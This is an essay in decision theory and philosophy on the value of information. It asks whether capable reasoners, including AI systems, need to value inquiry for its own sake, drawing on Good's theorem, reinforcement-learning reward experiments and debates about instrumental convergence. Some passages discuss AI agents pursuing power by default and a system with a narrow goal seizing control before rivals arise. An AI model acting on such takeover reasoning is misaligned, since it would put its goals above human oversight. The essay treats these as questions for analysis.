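Suppose the farmer can plant crop A, which pays 10 if the summer is wet and nothing if it is dry, or crop B, which pays 6 either way. Let H be the claim that the summer will be wet, and suppose she gives H a probability of 0.5. Without more information, A is worth 5 on average, so she plants B and gets 6.

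With a perfect forecast, half the time she will learn that H is true, plant A and get 10. The other half she will plant B and get 6. The average is 8, so she should pay up to 2 for the forecast.

Now suppose the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the summer is wet or dry. If it predicts a wet summer, H has a probability of 0.8 and A is worth 8, so she plants A. If it predicts a dry one, she plants B. Her average is 7, which already includes the one summer in ten when she plants A because of a false prediction and gets nothing.

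When a forecast that is right 55 per cent of the time predicts rain, A's value rises only to 5.5. She would plant B whatever it predicted, so her average stays at 6. In this example, a forecast has to be right more than 60 per cent of the time to help her.

A lover of truth would want even the 55 per cent forecast, because it improves her beliefs slightly. One common way to measure a belief's inaccuracy is to square the difference between the probability a person gives a claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. As Pettigrew explains, Graham Oddie proved a version of the theorem in 1997 for people who care about accuracy itself, showing that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's beliefs.

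| Forecast | Expected payoff | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.25 |
| Right 55% of the time | 6 | 0.2475 |
| Right 80% of the time | 7 | 0.16 |
| Perfect | 8 | 0 |

Suppose a lover of truth scores her plans by the earlier formula, G + λE, where E is the fall in squared error. The 55 per cent forecast is then worth 0.0025λ to her. If λ is 100, she would pay up to a quarter of a unit for it. A farmer who cared only about income would be indifferent to a free forecast and would not pay anything for it.

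So far the farmer has known which choice she faces. Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds when an agent is unsure which decision is coming, provided that the agent also takes into account what it learns from finding out which one it faces. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the price of B will fall before planting, so that it pays 5 instead of 6. At that price, following the 55 per cent forecast would raise the farmer's average from 5 to 5.25. So the forecast is worth 0.025 to her today, although she will probably never use it. An agent that expects to face thousands of different decisions has many small reasons of this kind to learn about subjects that don't matter to it yet.

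### When free information is unwelcome

Gathering information usually takes time or other resources. As Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information*, nobody thinks you must read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner. An agent can account for this by subtracting the value of what it would give up, including whatever else it could do with the time, from the value of the information.

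"Free" must also mean that learning the information doesn't change how good the outcomes are. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give the example of a friend who offers to tell you what is planned for your surprise party. Knowing the plan would spoil the surprise you wanted, so the information isn't free in this sense, even if your friend charges nothing for it.

Other people may also react to what an agent learns. Suppose the farmer wants to insure her crop against drought, and the insurer finds out that she has seen an accurate private forecast. The insurer will suspect that she wants insurance because the forecast was bad, and may refuse to sell it to her. She would have been better off if everyone had known that she hadn't looked. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), which is mainly about agents that inquire into their own values, traces such failures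 to a condition of Good's theorem, which is that the agent's actions must not alter how likely the various states of the world are. This condition often fails in dealings with rivals. That seriously limits the theorem in practice, because many important decisions involve other people, though an agent can sometimes avoid the problem by looking in secret.

The remaining exceptions involve agents who don't reason as the theorem assumes. Many people prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. No expected-utility maximizer can have both preferences. Lara Buchak thinks people with both preferences can be rational. As Ahmed describes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, her theory allows for them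 by adding a third element to probability and utility, a function for the agent's attitude to risk. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak argues that for some agents the gains from good evidence don't outweigh the risk of misleading evidence.

The farmer's choice shows how this can happen. On Buchak's theory, an agent values a gamble by starting with the worst payoff and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by some function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose a cautious farmer squares the probability. If she reads the 80 per cent forecast and follows it, she has a 0.4 chance of getting 10, a 0.5 chance of getting 6 and a 0.1 chance of getting nothing. To her this is worth

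(0.9² × 6) + (0.4² × 4) = 5.5.

Planting B without looking is worth 6 to her, so she would rather not look, and would give up as much as half a unit to avoid looking. She would still accept a perfect forecast, which is worth 7, because it carries no risk of ending up with nothing.

If the 80 per cent forecast predicted a wet summer, A would then be worth 0.8² × 10 = 6.4 to her, and she would plant it rather than ignore the forecast. She can foresee this, so she avoids the forecast. If she could commit in advance to planting B whatever she read, reading it would do no harm.

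Bradley and Steele describe a similar problem for an agent who doesn't have exact probabilities. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone will toss a coin to choose an urn, then draw a marble from it. You can bet on black, winning 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. The chance of black is exactly 0.5, so the bet is worth 1.

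Suppose you can first learn which urn the coin toss selected. For all you know, that urn might contain only black marbles or no black marbles. If you represent your ignorance by the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1, the bet is now worth anything from −1 to 3. A person who picks the option with the best worst case will refuse the bet and get nothing. Since she can foresee this, she would pay up to almost 1 not to learn which urn it is. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive decision rule, which sometimes allows people to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires them to.

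*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) gives a condition that covers this kind of case. For an agent that judges plans by their worst case, free information can't be bad as long as the agent can adopt a plan to ignore it. It can be bad if the agent has to act on what it sees. These exceptions therefore matter less for a reasoner that can commit to a plan and keep to it.

Good's proof also assumes that the agent is sure it will conditionalize. Neth argues that nobody should be certain of this, if only because anybody might have a stroke. Suppose the farmer fears that she would respond backwards to the 80 per cent forecast, planting B when it predicts rain and A when it doesn't. That would bring her only 4 on average, so she should avoid the forecast if she thinks the chance of responding backwards is more than one in three. If the chance is one in a hundred, looking still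 brings her 6.97 on average. Doubts of this kind matter mostly when the information was worth little anyway, or when someone is trying to confuse her.

Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception, which involves a clock with one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. You can see where the hand points only to within one position, so if it points to 53, you learn that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so you think the number is probably even, though it is odd. If the hand points to an even number, you will think the number is probably odd. Suppose you can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is odd, or for a similar bet on even. You would decline both bets without looking, but if you look, you will buy the losing one every time.

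You can't correct for this, even though you know how the clock works. You would have to know that your evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54", from which you could work out that the hand was at 53, and your eyesight isn't that good. Good's proof assumes that the possible results of an observation exclude one another, but here they overlap. Ahmed and Salow argue that the problem remains even if a glance leaves you most confident in the middle position, as long as you give more than a 25 per cent chance to the position on each side. They may be right that perception can work like this, but an agent that kept a record of its bets would soon notice that it lost whenever it looked.

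Many of the same exceptions apply to people who value truth for its own sake. In the clock case, looking would raise a person's squared error about whether the number is odd from 0.25 to about 0.44, although she would also learn roughly where the hand was. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if Buchak's kind of caution about risk is rational, avoiding evidence can sometimes be commendable even for someone who wants accurate beliefs. So the exceptions don't show that practical reasoners have a special weakness that valuing truth for its own sake would fix.

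Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing "look before you leap" with a safer principle: make your action depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so without giving anything up. You needn't learn the answer yourself. For example, you could program a computer to detect which metal a coin is made of and bet on heads or tails accordingly, even if you never find out the metal yourself. This dependence is all that a purely practical reasoner wants from the truth. Knowing the truth is usually the best way to achieve it, but if a machine can do so just as well, the reasoner loses nothing by remaining ignorant.

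### Information and randomly chosen goals

Bostrom observed that many kinds of agents will want information as a means to other things. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea precise. He asks what we can predict about an agent if we know only that it wants something and maximizes expected utility. He represents our ignorance of its goals by drawing them at random, in a way that favours no outcome over any other and excludes no combination of preferences.

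Tarsney describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. If the farmer has no forecast, planting A gives her an even chance of a rich harvest or none, while planting B guarantees a modest one. She can also toss a coin to decide, which gives her a 25 per cent chance of a rich harvest, a 50 per cent chance of a modest one and a 25 per cent chance of none.

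The 55 per cent forecast gives her a lottery she couldn't get before. If she plants A when it predicts rain and B when it doesn't, her chances become 27.5, 50 and 22.5 per cent. She doesn't want this lottery, because she values a modest harvest at 6, but another farmer who valued a modest harvest at 5 would. The forecast doesn't remove any options, since either farmer can ignore it.

Tarsney proves that if one situation offers all the lotteries of another plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Some goals give the agent a reason to prefer the larger set, and none gives it a reason to prefer the smaller one. Free information can only add lotteries, so he concludes that gathering information is a convergent instrumental goal, one that helps with a very wide range of final goals. He also counts improvements in an agent's thinking as information when they let it learn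 more from evidence it already has.

This supports Bostrom's position over the strict claim that only a love of truth could lead a reasoner to inquire. If we picked an agent's goals at random, we would have no reason to expect truth to be prominent among them, but we could still predict that the agent would tend to accept free information.

The prediction is weaker when gathering information takes time or resources that the agent could use for something else. An agent that spends a year in a library can't spend that year earning money or building factories, so each choice makes some lotteries available and rules out others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of situations can settle all such comparisons for agents with unknown goals. An agent content with most outcomes will mainly want to prevent the few it hates, whereas an agent that is hard to please will mainly want to bring about the few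 it likes, so they may disagree about whether the library is worth a year. Tarsney also doesn't claim that people will build AI systems with anything like random goals.

### The odd patch of dirt

The theorem deals with an observation already offered to the agent. Scientists also have to think of observations to make, often without knowing how the results might be useful. A responsibilist might say that love of truth is necessary here, because people who wanted only useful results would never have begun to study things like magnetism.

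Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, reply to this kind of argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that an agent has to investigate new things to be effective, and that an agent with no interest in doing so would do well to give itself a love of discovery if that were the only remedy. But they think this is a false dilemma, because an agent can also investigate things when it estimates that the information will be worth the effort.

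*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* makes a similar point by separating three meanings of "curiosity": a pleasure that people value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave to animals, and the behaviour of noticing surprises and investigating them until they make sense. A capable reasoner needs the behaviour, but that doesn't show it needs the drive or the pleasure.

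Yudkowsky and Soares then consider the best case for the other side. You notice an odd-looking patch of dirt. You have no reason to think it matters, so calculation doesn't seem to justify digging. A curious person digs anyway, just to know, and finds buried treasure.

They answer that people's curiosity is more selective than the story suggests. A strange squawking in the bathroom will make you very curious, a discoloured patch of ground will make you a little curious, and finding your hand still attached to your wrist in the morning won't make you curious at all. Evolution tuned these reactions because investigating some kinds of surprise was useful more often than investigating others. An agent that doesn't feel curiosity could study the record of which investigations were useful, recognise that some information turns out to be valuable for reasons nobody could foresee, and adopt a policy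 of looking for it. It might always investigate squawking, and dig up odd patches of ground whenever digging took little effort.

Suppose one odd patch in 500 hides something worth 1,000 hours of the agent's work, and the rest hide nothing. Each patch is worth two hours on average, so the agent should dig whenever digging takes less than two hours, without having to guess what is under any particular patch.

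The same reply works for science. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, considers the objection that an AI that wanted only paperclips would neglect electromagnetism and fall behind more curious agents. The objector is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the AI does. If the AI reasons at least as well as the objector, it will also know this and study electromagnetism.

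This seems right about electromagnetism now that people know how useful it is, but it is less convincing about a subject that nobody has explored. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before anyone used them to encrypt messages, and an agent would have needed a good estimate of how often such studies turn out to be useful. If its estimate was too low, it would have neglected prime numbers, while a lover of truth might have studied them anyway. The argument therefore depends on whether a capable reasoner can estimate the rate of unforeseen benefits reasonably well, even in fields that have not yet produced any.

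There is some reason to think that an agent that values truth only as a means to other goals could choose what to investigate at least as well as human curiosity does. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people were long satisfied with the idea that Thor throws lightning bolts when he is angry, and that students are often bored by the mathematics that explains lightning. Evolution shaped human curiosity before science existed, so curiosity doesn't reliably lead people to the most useful questions. Pritchard's refined lover of truth, who wants to understand the fundamental nature of reality, would probably do better, since deep theories tend to have many unexpected uses. But a practical reasoner can also notice that pattern and study deep theories because of it. In general, if an agent can recognize the kinds of cases where curiosity is useful, it can investigate them without being curious.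 This argument doesn't cover cases that follow no pattern the agent can detect, or agents too limited to estimate which investigations would be useful.

Exploration may also be possible without curiosity or calculation. A commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* imagines a fleet of robots that pool all their experience. Each robot could commit itself fanatically to one hypothesis and act on it until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the rest of the fleet would learn from the result. The fleet would explore very thoroughly even though no robot in it was curious.

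Yudkowsky and Soares think that an agent that wanted only to make titanium cubes, and already investigated things for that purpose, would refuse an offer to make it curious as well. It would see the offer much as you would see a drug that made you delighted whenever you opened a car door. You open car doors to go somewhere, and if you came to love opening them, you might stand there opening and closing the door. Similarly, a chess player who became fond of her pawns would probably play worse. The agent might correctly predict that it would enjoy being curious and would never want to change back, but it would also predict that it would make fewer cubes.

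The comparison assumes that the agent's estimates are already good. A chess player who tended to waste her pawns might well improve if she grew fond of them. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't claim that real AI systems will work by pure calculation. They allow that training which rewards exploration could give an AI its own drives to investigate things, though they doubt these would closely resemble human curiosity. Their argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that capable reasoners must value discovery for its own sake than against the forecast that some will.

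### Where the two reasoners would act differently

A skilled practical reasoner and an equally skilled lover of truth would do much of the same science. Their behaviour would differ in cases such as these:

- Someone offers them evidence too weak to change any decision they might face. The lover of truth will pay a little for it, and the practical reasoner will pay nothing.
- The farmer has planted her last crop, sold the farm and been handed a sealed envelope with a perfect forecast for the summer. She will open it only if she is curious.
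- A machine makes excellent predictions, and nobody knows how. The practical reasoner will study it just enough to learn when it might fail, while the lover of truth will want to know why it works.
- A line of research will probably be useful, but only in three hundred years. A practical reasoner whose goals concern the next decade has no reason to pursue it.
- Further search has stopped paying. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It spends a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying recipes, then makes the best one for the rest of time. A lover of truth would still have questions, though perhaps not about cheesecake.
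- Learning something would do practical harm, as when an insurer is watching. The practical reasoner will look away whenever the harm is greater than the practical benefit, but the lover of truth also has to consider what she would miss.
- Memory is running short. The practical reasoner will erase whatever it no longer expects to use, such as the history of a war that can't affect its plans, and the lover of truth will give up something else first if she can.

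## Why limited or competing reasoners might value inquiry for itself

As Yudkowsky and Soares argue, a practical reasoner can manage without curiosity if it can estimate which investigations will be worth the effort, but many reasoners can't make that estimate. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without a reward. Under some conditions hungry rats will explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and rats will even cross an electrified grid to reach one. They probably haven't calculated the value of what they might find there.

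Psychologists once hoped to explain exploration as a learned means to other things. In Clark Hull's theory, animals start life with a few basic drives, such as hunger and thirst, and come to like whatever has gone along with satisfying them. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, explains why exploration doesn't fit this theory. Babies explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring helps satisfy their other drives. A liking learned through food also fades if food stops following, whereas animals keep exploring even when no food follows. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, yet it seems to have produced animals that explore for the sake of exploring. If exploring for its own sake helped them leave offspring, a designer might have a similar reason to make a machine curious.

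### Choosing what an agent wants

Reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as they can. Programmers usually reward a program for exactly what they want from it, but they don't have to. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives the example of a programmer who wants a chess program to win. She might also reward it for taking the other player's queen, because a program rewarded only for winning gets no feedback until the game ends.

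Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward would make an agent do best by some separate measure F, such as how many worms it eats or how many offspring it has. The best reward is

r* = arg maxᵣ 𝔼[F(hᵣ)],

where hᵣ is the whole history of an agent that pursues the reward r, and 𝔼 is the average over the histories that might result. The designer can include F itself among the candidate rewards, so the best candidate is never worse than F. It may seem odd that any other candidate could be better, since you would expect an agent to get the most food by wanting food.

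Singh and colleagues put an agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score went up whenever it had just eaten. Drinking added nothing to the score, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 ways of rewarding the agent based on its hunger and thirst, and every reward that beat the best food-only reward included a penalty for thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because agents penalized too heavily for thirst drank a lot and ate less.

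An agent that cared only about food could have learned that it needed water to eat, but it learned slowly and lived for only 75,000 steps. An agent that also disliked thirst for its own sake had a reason to go to the water before it had learned why it needed water.

In another experiment, which Singh and colleagues describe as a kind of play, the food was in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 rewards made opening a box less unpleasant than anything else a hungry agent could do. The agent therefore practised finding and opening boxes while they were empty, and was ready when the food arrived. Some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

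These results show that an agent with little time or a poor method of learning can benefit from valuing a means as if it were an end. They don't show anything special about inquiry, since thirst has nothing to do with knowledge, but inquiry is a good candidate for being valued this way because it is one of the most widely useful means.

### The bird and the worm

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, looked more closely at which kinds of limits make such a reward useful. They simulated a bird on a three-by-three grid whose rows are corridors, each with a dead end on the right. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two.

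In their first experiment the bird can always see the worm, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is farther away than that, every move looks equally good to a bird that wants only worms, so it moves at random. Sorg and colleagues then added a bonus for taking an action that the bird hadn't taken recently in the same position. If it last took the action c steps ago, the bonus is proportional to

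1 − 1/c,

which is 0 for something it did on the previous step and 0.9 for something it did ten steps ago. The bonus stops the bird from dithering in one corridor and sooner or later brings it close enough to the worm to plan the rest of the route.

They searched for the best mixture of food and bonus at each planning depth. At depth 0 the bonus made no difference, because a bird that doesn't plan acts randomly whatever its rewards are. From depth 8 on it also made no difference, because the bird never needs to look farther ahead than that. The bonus helped most at the depths in between, sometimes as much as two or more extra steps of planning.

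In the second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it needed to, but it could see the worm only when they were on the same square. It also relied only on its current observation, so it didn't take into account that it had just found a corridor empty. Sorg and colleagues compared four agents over 200,000 steps.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only food | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
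| Moves at random | 0.0060 | about 1,200 |
| Wants food and the bonus | 0.0745 | about 14,900 |
| Unbounded | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The bird that wanted only food did about 700 times worse than one that moved at random. After eating at the end of a corridor, it expected to find food there again. But each new worm appears somewhere else and stays there until the bird eats it, so a bird that keeps returning to the wrong place might never eat again. In the shorter lives of 10,000 steps that Singh and colleagues simulated, it ate an average of 1.1 worms.

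The bonus made the bird more successful but didn't correct its model of the world, which still predicted food in the wrong places. The best mixture gave the bonus nearly seven times as much weight as food, which was enough to keep the bird moving. The unbounded agent did better without any bonus, because it remembered where it had looked and so had accurate beliefs about where the worm might still be.

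In a third experiment, the best reward made the bird avoid what it didn't understand. The middle of the grid was a dark room of two squares that the bird couldn't tell apart. A bird rewarded only for food kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because it expected to come out on the other side sometimes. Sorg and colleagues let the reward depend on food, on how rarely the bird had tried an action, and on how badly its model predicted what happened in a place. The search gave bad predictions a large negative weight. The bird then walked around the dark room and ate 0.0895 worms per step instead of 0.0138, almost as many as the best agent that stays out of the room. The same mixture also worked well in another world, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm.

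Sorg compares this motive to anxiety. A lover of truth would have wanted to find out about the dark room. But the bird's model contained a false assumption that experience could not correct, and the bird did better by keeping away.

### How limited is a capable reasoner?

In 2010 Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an unbounded agent would gain nothing from a special reward. Sorg states this outright in the dissertation. At least one possible way of responding to experience does as well as possible by the designer's measure. An unbounded agent is free to use any such way, including that one, so no change of reward could improve on it.

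The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, make a similar point about people. They argue that someone who fully understood how the world works would do strictly better wanting only as many descendants as possible than also wanting food and sex. On their view, evolution gave people these other desires because people lack that understanding. It also left many people afraid of a snake even after they are told it is harmless.

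If "highly capable" meant "unbounded", this would count heavily against the functional claim that a capable reasoner must value inquiry for its own sake. But no real reasoner is unbounded. Sorg points out that the world is too large for an agent to model or learn exactly, and this would be true of a superintelligence too.

How much an agent's limits matter depends on its task. In the bird's world, looking eight steps ahead is as good as having no limits, but it would be far too few for running a railway. A capable reasoner may therefore need no curiosity for work it has mastered but still benefit from some in scientific research, where nobody can foresee what most experiments will lead to. People also tend to give harder tasks to more capable systems, so the gap between ability and task may not close as ability grows.

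Designers can also make up for a reasoner's limits without a special reward. The bird's designer could have given it a fixed habit of checking the corridors in turn. Designers can also have a planner estimate how promising the situation looks at the point where it stops looking ahead, as chess programs do. That is closer to valuing the situation as a means. Sorg shows that well-chosen rewards can do everything these estimates can, and found that the rewards did better in several tests, including the board game Othello. This is some evidence that valuing a means for itself can work better than roughly estimating its usefulness. But the tests were about designed rewards in general, and a more capable reasoner could make better estimates.

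It could also know about its own limits, which none of the birds did. A woman who notices that she always looks for her keys in the same three places can make a rule of looking somewhere else, even if she has no idea where they are. The experiments support the weaker functional claim that some bounded agents do better with a final interest in exploring than without one. They don't show that this holds for an agent that can recognize its limits and adopt rules to make up for them.

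### Noisy televisions

The bird's bonus resembles a love of truth in that it is a final value, at least in these simple programs. The bird plans its actions to collect the bonus and has no further purpose. But it gets the bonus for doing something it hasn't done lately, whether or not it learns anything, much as a man might pace while he waits for news without being an inquirer. In the first experiment, the bird can see the worm the whole time. After a thousand tours of the corridors, the next tour is as rewarding as ever.

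Other bonuses, which reward agents for visiting unfamiliar places, meeting surprises or gaining information, come closer to curiosity. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) explains why such bonuses often help. Many common learning programs choose whatever looks best given their current beliefs, without accounting for what they will learn along the way. They therefore leave out the value of information, and the bonus roughly makes up for this.

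Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. The weed is usually the best food in the area, but one time in ten a nearby bush is better. Suppose the weed provides 1 unit of food a day, the bush provides 3 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and moving between them takes a day. A caterpillar with T days to live gets T units if it stays where it is. If it tries the bush, and comes back when there is nothing to eat, it can expect

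0.1 × 3(T − 1) + 0.9 × (T − 2) = 1.2T − 2.1,

which is more than T when it has at least 11 days left. A caterpillar that ignores what it will learn never goes, however long it has to live, because the bush provides only 0.3 units a day on average. A bonus of slightly over 2 units for visiting somewhere new would be enough to send it. With 30 days to live, it would then get 33.9 units of food on average instead of 30. But if it had only 5 days to live, the same bonus would leave it with 3.9 units instead of 5. A caterpillar that could do the sum would go in the first case and stay at home in the second.

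A bonus can also fail completely. Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever it fails to predict what it will see next. The reward may send it to unfamiliar places until it comes across a television that changes channels at random. It can never predict the next picture, so it stays and watches. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem. If they reward accurate predictions instead, the agent may sit in front of a blank wall. Lidayan and colleagues say that the bonus then no longer matches the value of information. Watching the television doesn't help the agent do anything better, whereas finding that part of a maze is empty lets it search the rest.

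A designer could try to fix this problem by rewarding the agent for improving its predictions, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed. The agent should then stop watching the television, because it never gets better at predicting what will appear. But it might still spend years watching a screen that showed pages of a telephone directory, which it could learn. Victor, who devoted his life to the history of Kuntsevo, has the same problem. To avoid it, the designer would have to say which knowledge is worth having, and would then face Pritchard's difficulty about which truths are fundamental.

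Lidayan and colleagues prove that one kind of bonus never misleads an agent that learns well enough. Let φ(h) measure something about the agent's history h, such as how many different places it has visited. Let γ, a number slightly below 1, be the factor by which the agent discounts rewards for each step it has to wait. When its history grows from h to h′, the agent gets

γφ(h′) − φ(h).

If you add up these bonuses and deductions over a very long life, discounting the later ones, nearly everything cancels. The total is −φ(h₀), where h₀ is the agent's history at the start, so nothing the agent does afterwards can change it. Visiting a new place brings an immediate bonus, followed by small deductions for the rest of the agent's life. A short-sighted agent responds to the bonus and explores, but a perfect planner ignores it because the total will be the same whatever it does. They prove that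 any other form of bonus can mislead even an optimal learner.

In the earlier formula, G + λE, a bonus of this kind acts like a positive λ for a short-sighted agent and like a λ of zero for a perfect planner. But an agent with a real love of truth is willing to give up some other things for knowledge, however far ahead it can see. That willingness is also why a love of truth can do harm by some other measure.

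### Minds in competition

The British philosopher Nick Land thinks that competition, too, favours minds that value thinking. He considers self-preservation, efficiency and the pursuit of resources the only real final goals, whereas other writers treat them as means that suit almost any goal. His reason is that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating something useful. He thinks the greatest of these goals is an intelligent mind's drive to become more intelligent, which he calls the "will-to-think".

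Land imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would greatly increase his intelligence but might change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. A person with the will-to-think would take it. Land thinks refusing is self-defeating, because anyone who gives reasons for refusing is relying on thought. But people can rely on thought without valuing it above everything else, just as you can rely on your car to get home without agreeing to go wherever it takes you. Gandhi could also look for a pill whose effects he understood better.

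The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* develops Land's idea into an argument about which minds will survive. It concedes that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it, that no argument would persuade every possible mind, and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist. It also concedes that a crude but powerful system could do terrible damage before it reflected on its goals. It denies only that fixed and petty goals are the likely result when minds arise, improve themselves and compete in a complicated world. This is a claim about what is likely, so it could be right even if Bostrom is right about what is possible.

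According to the essay, a petty goal handicaps a mind that has to compete. A mind that learned to want paperclips starts with an everyday idea of what a paperclip is, and has to keep working out what counts as one as its understanding of physics changes. It must also turn down changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. The essay predicts that a rival that wanted intelligence and more options for their own sake would have an advantage. Intelligence helps in nearly all environments, whereas a trait like claws helps only in some, so over time selection should favour minds that want more intelligence. The essay draws on the writer Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis", which holds that an agent's goals and beliefs don't separate neatly, but the essay adds that the resulting changes have a direction.

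The essay offers human history as weak evidence. Evolution gave people a desire for status and an urge to explore nearby land, and some of their descendants now study radiation from the early universe or play chess so obsessively that it ruins their lives. But the essay acknowledges that people also remain very interested in food and romance. Both sides can explain why some human goals have become much more abstract while others have hardly changed.

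An obvious reply is that the paperclip-maker can do as much science as its rivals while this is useful, and make its paperclips later. The essay accepts that a mind can act curious without valuing knowledge for its own sake, but says that this doesn't settle which minds selection will favour. That is fair, since a small disadvantage can add up over time. Suppose one mind doubles its resources every year, while another multiplies its resources by only 1.98 because it spends some effort on keeping its goal. After 10 years the second mind has 90 per cent as much as the first, but after 70 years it has less than half.

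However, a mind that values intelligence for itself may not have an advantage over one that wants something else, such as paperclips. It too must decide what its goal means whenever its picture of the world changes, and intelligence is hardly a clearer idea than a paperclip. It may also put resources into becoming more intelligent than it needs to be, leaving less for needs such as defence. Similarly, the agents that most liked opening boxes ate less than agents that liked it moderately. If selection favours survival and growth, the fittest minds should pursue intelligence only as far as it helps them survive and grow. A good planner with almost any long-term goal can do that without valuing thought for itself.

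The essay concedes that its opponents' strongest argument is that a system with a petty goal might gain control of everything before selection had time to work, and then stop any rivals from arising. It answers that such a system would still need a great deal of intelligence to watch for threats, repair itself and control its own descendants. This seems right, but the system could use its intelligence for those purposes alone, and no rival would be left to punish it for doing so. The essay also calls it implausible that a mind could conquer the world without noticing that its goal was an accident of training. But perhaps it would notice and not mind, just as parents who learn how evolution explains their love for their children don't usually love them any less.

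A reader who commented on the essay pointed to ants, which are very successful because they fit their surroundings so well. Simple programs that replicated quickly using few resources, and copied useful tricks from one another, might likewise outcompete a few very intelligent minds. Someone replied that ants aren't competing with people to control the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. But people have tried this with mosquitoes and bacteria, and many of them have adapted.

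The essay lists five findings that would count against its view:

- Increasingly capable models keep exactly the goals they had in training, even when their understanding of the world changes greatly.
- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards a general interest in having more options.
- Agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence in complex environments.
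- Reflection tends not to unsettle narrow goals in people or AI systems.
- A single system locks in a petty goal before selection can have any effect.

Researchers could try the third test in simulations, although the bird experiments suggest that the winner would depend on the environment and the agents' limits. The other tests are harder to apply. One reader who found the essay's argument plausible had trouble stating it precisely enough to bet on. If the last test went against the essay, there might be nobody left to learn the result.

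The argument also depends on who does the selecting. At present, companies decide which AI systems to develop further and which to drop, and they need to please their customers. A system that neglected its work to become more intelligent would probably not last long. Even in open competition, a mind that wanted more intelligence would not necessarily love truth. It would want to become more able, but it might have no interest in who wrote Shakespeare's plays.

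### Would a mind that could rewrite itself stay curious?

A rat can't decide to be less curious, but an AI system might be able to change its own goals. It would then face the optimal reward problem as both the designer and the agent.

Suppose a reasoner wants only worms and knows that it is short-sighted. If it has no better remedy, it should give itself a liking for actions it hasn't tried recently, because it will then eat more. If it later acquires an excellent memory, it should remove this liking, or it will probably keep exploring corridors that it knows are empty. But by then it may not want to, because it values exploring as well as worms and will count losing that against the change. A reasoner that foresaw this would avoid giving itself a permanent love of exploring. It might instead adopt a temporary rule to explore, or use a bonus for exploring that cancels out over time.

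A mind that already values knowledge for its own sake would judge the matter differently. If it scores its plans by G + λE, it will score a plan to rewrite itself the same way. Becoming indifferent to knowledge would probably lead it to learn less, so it would refuse unless the gain in G made up for the loss. It might still choose to weaken its curiosity if that would improve its knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij's Sandy, for example, would have good reason to make herself less eager to know things if she could, because her eagerness kept leading her into error.

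A mind could therefore keep a love of exploring long after it needed it, just as people in rich countries have kept a taste for sugar that was more useful when food was scarce. This persistence is a better reason to expect curiosity in very capable minds than any advantage curiosity would still give them, but it applies only to minds that acquired the love while it was useful. Strong competition would make surplus curiosity less likely to last, since a rival that had got rid of it would have more time and resources for other things.

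Sorg built an agent that does something close to rewriting itself. As it runs, it gradually adjusts its own reward in whatever direction brings more of what the designer wants. The computing power needed for these adjustments is proportional to what the agent already uses, so even a very limited agent can make them. In several simulated worlds, Sorg's agent did better than agents that used the designer's goal as their reward.

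If an agent's reward includes a bonus for exploring, the part of the program that makes plans pursues exploration as an end. The part that adjusts the reward treats exploration as a means, and reduces the bonus when exploring stops being useful. Whether the agent values exploring for its own sake depends on which part you count as the agent. People may be a little like this too. A scientist can be absorbed in a problem for its own sake and later decide to drop it because it will never get her a job.

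## What studies of people and AI systems show

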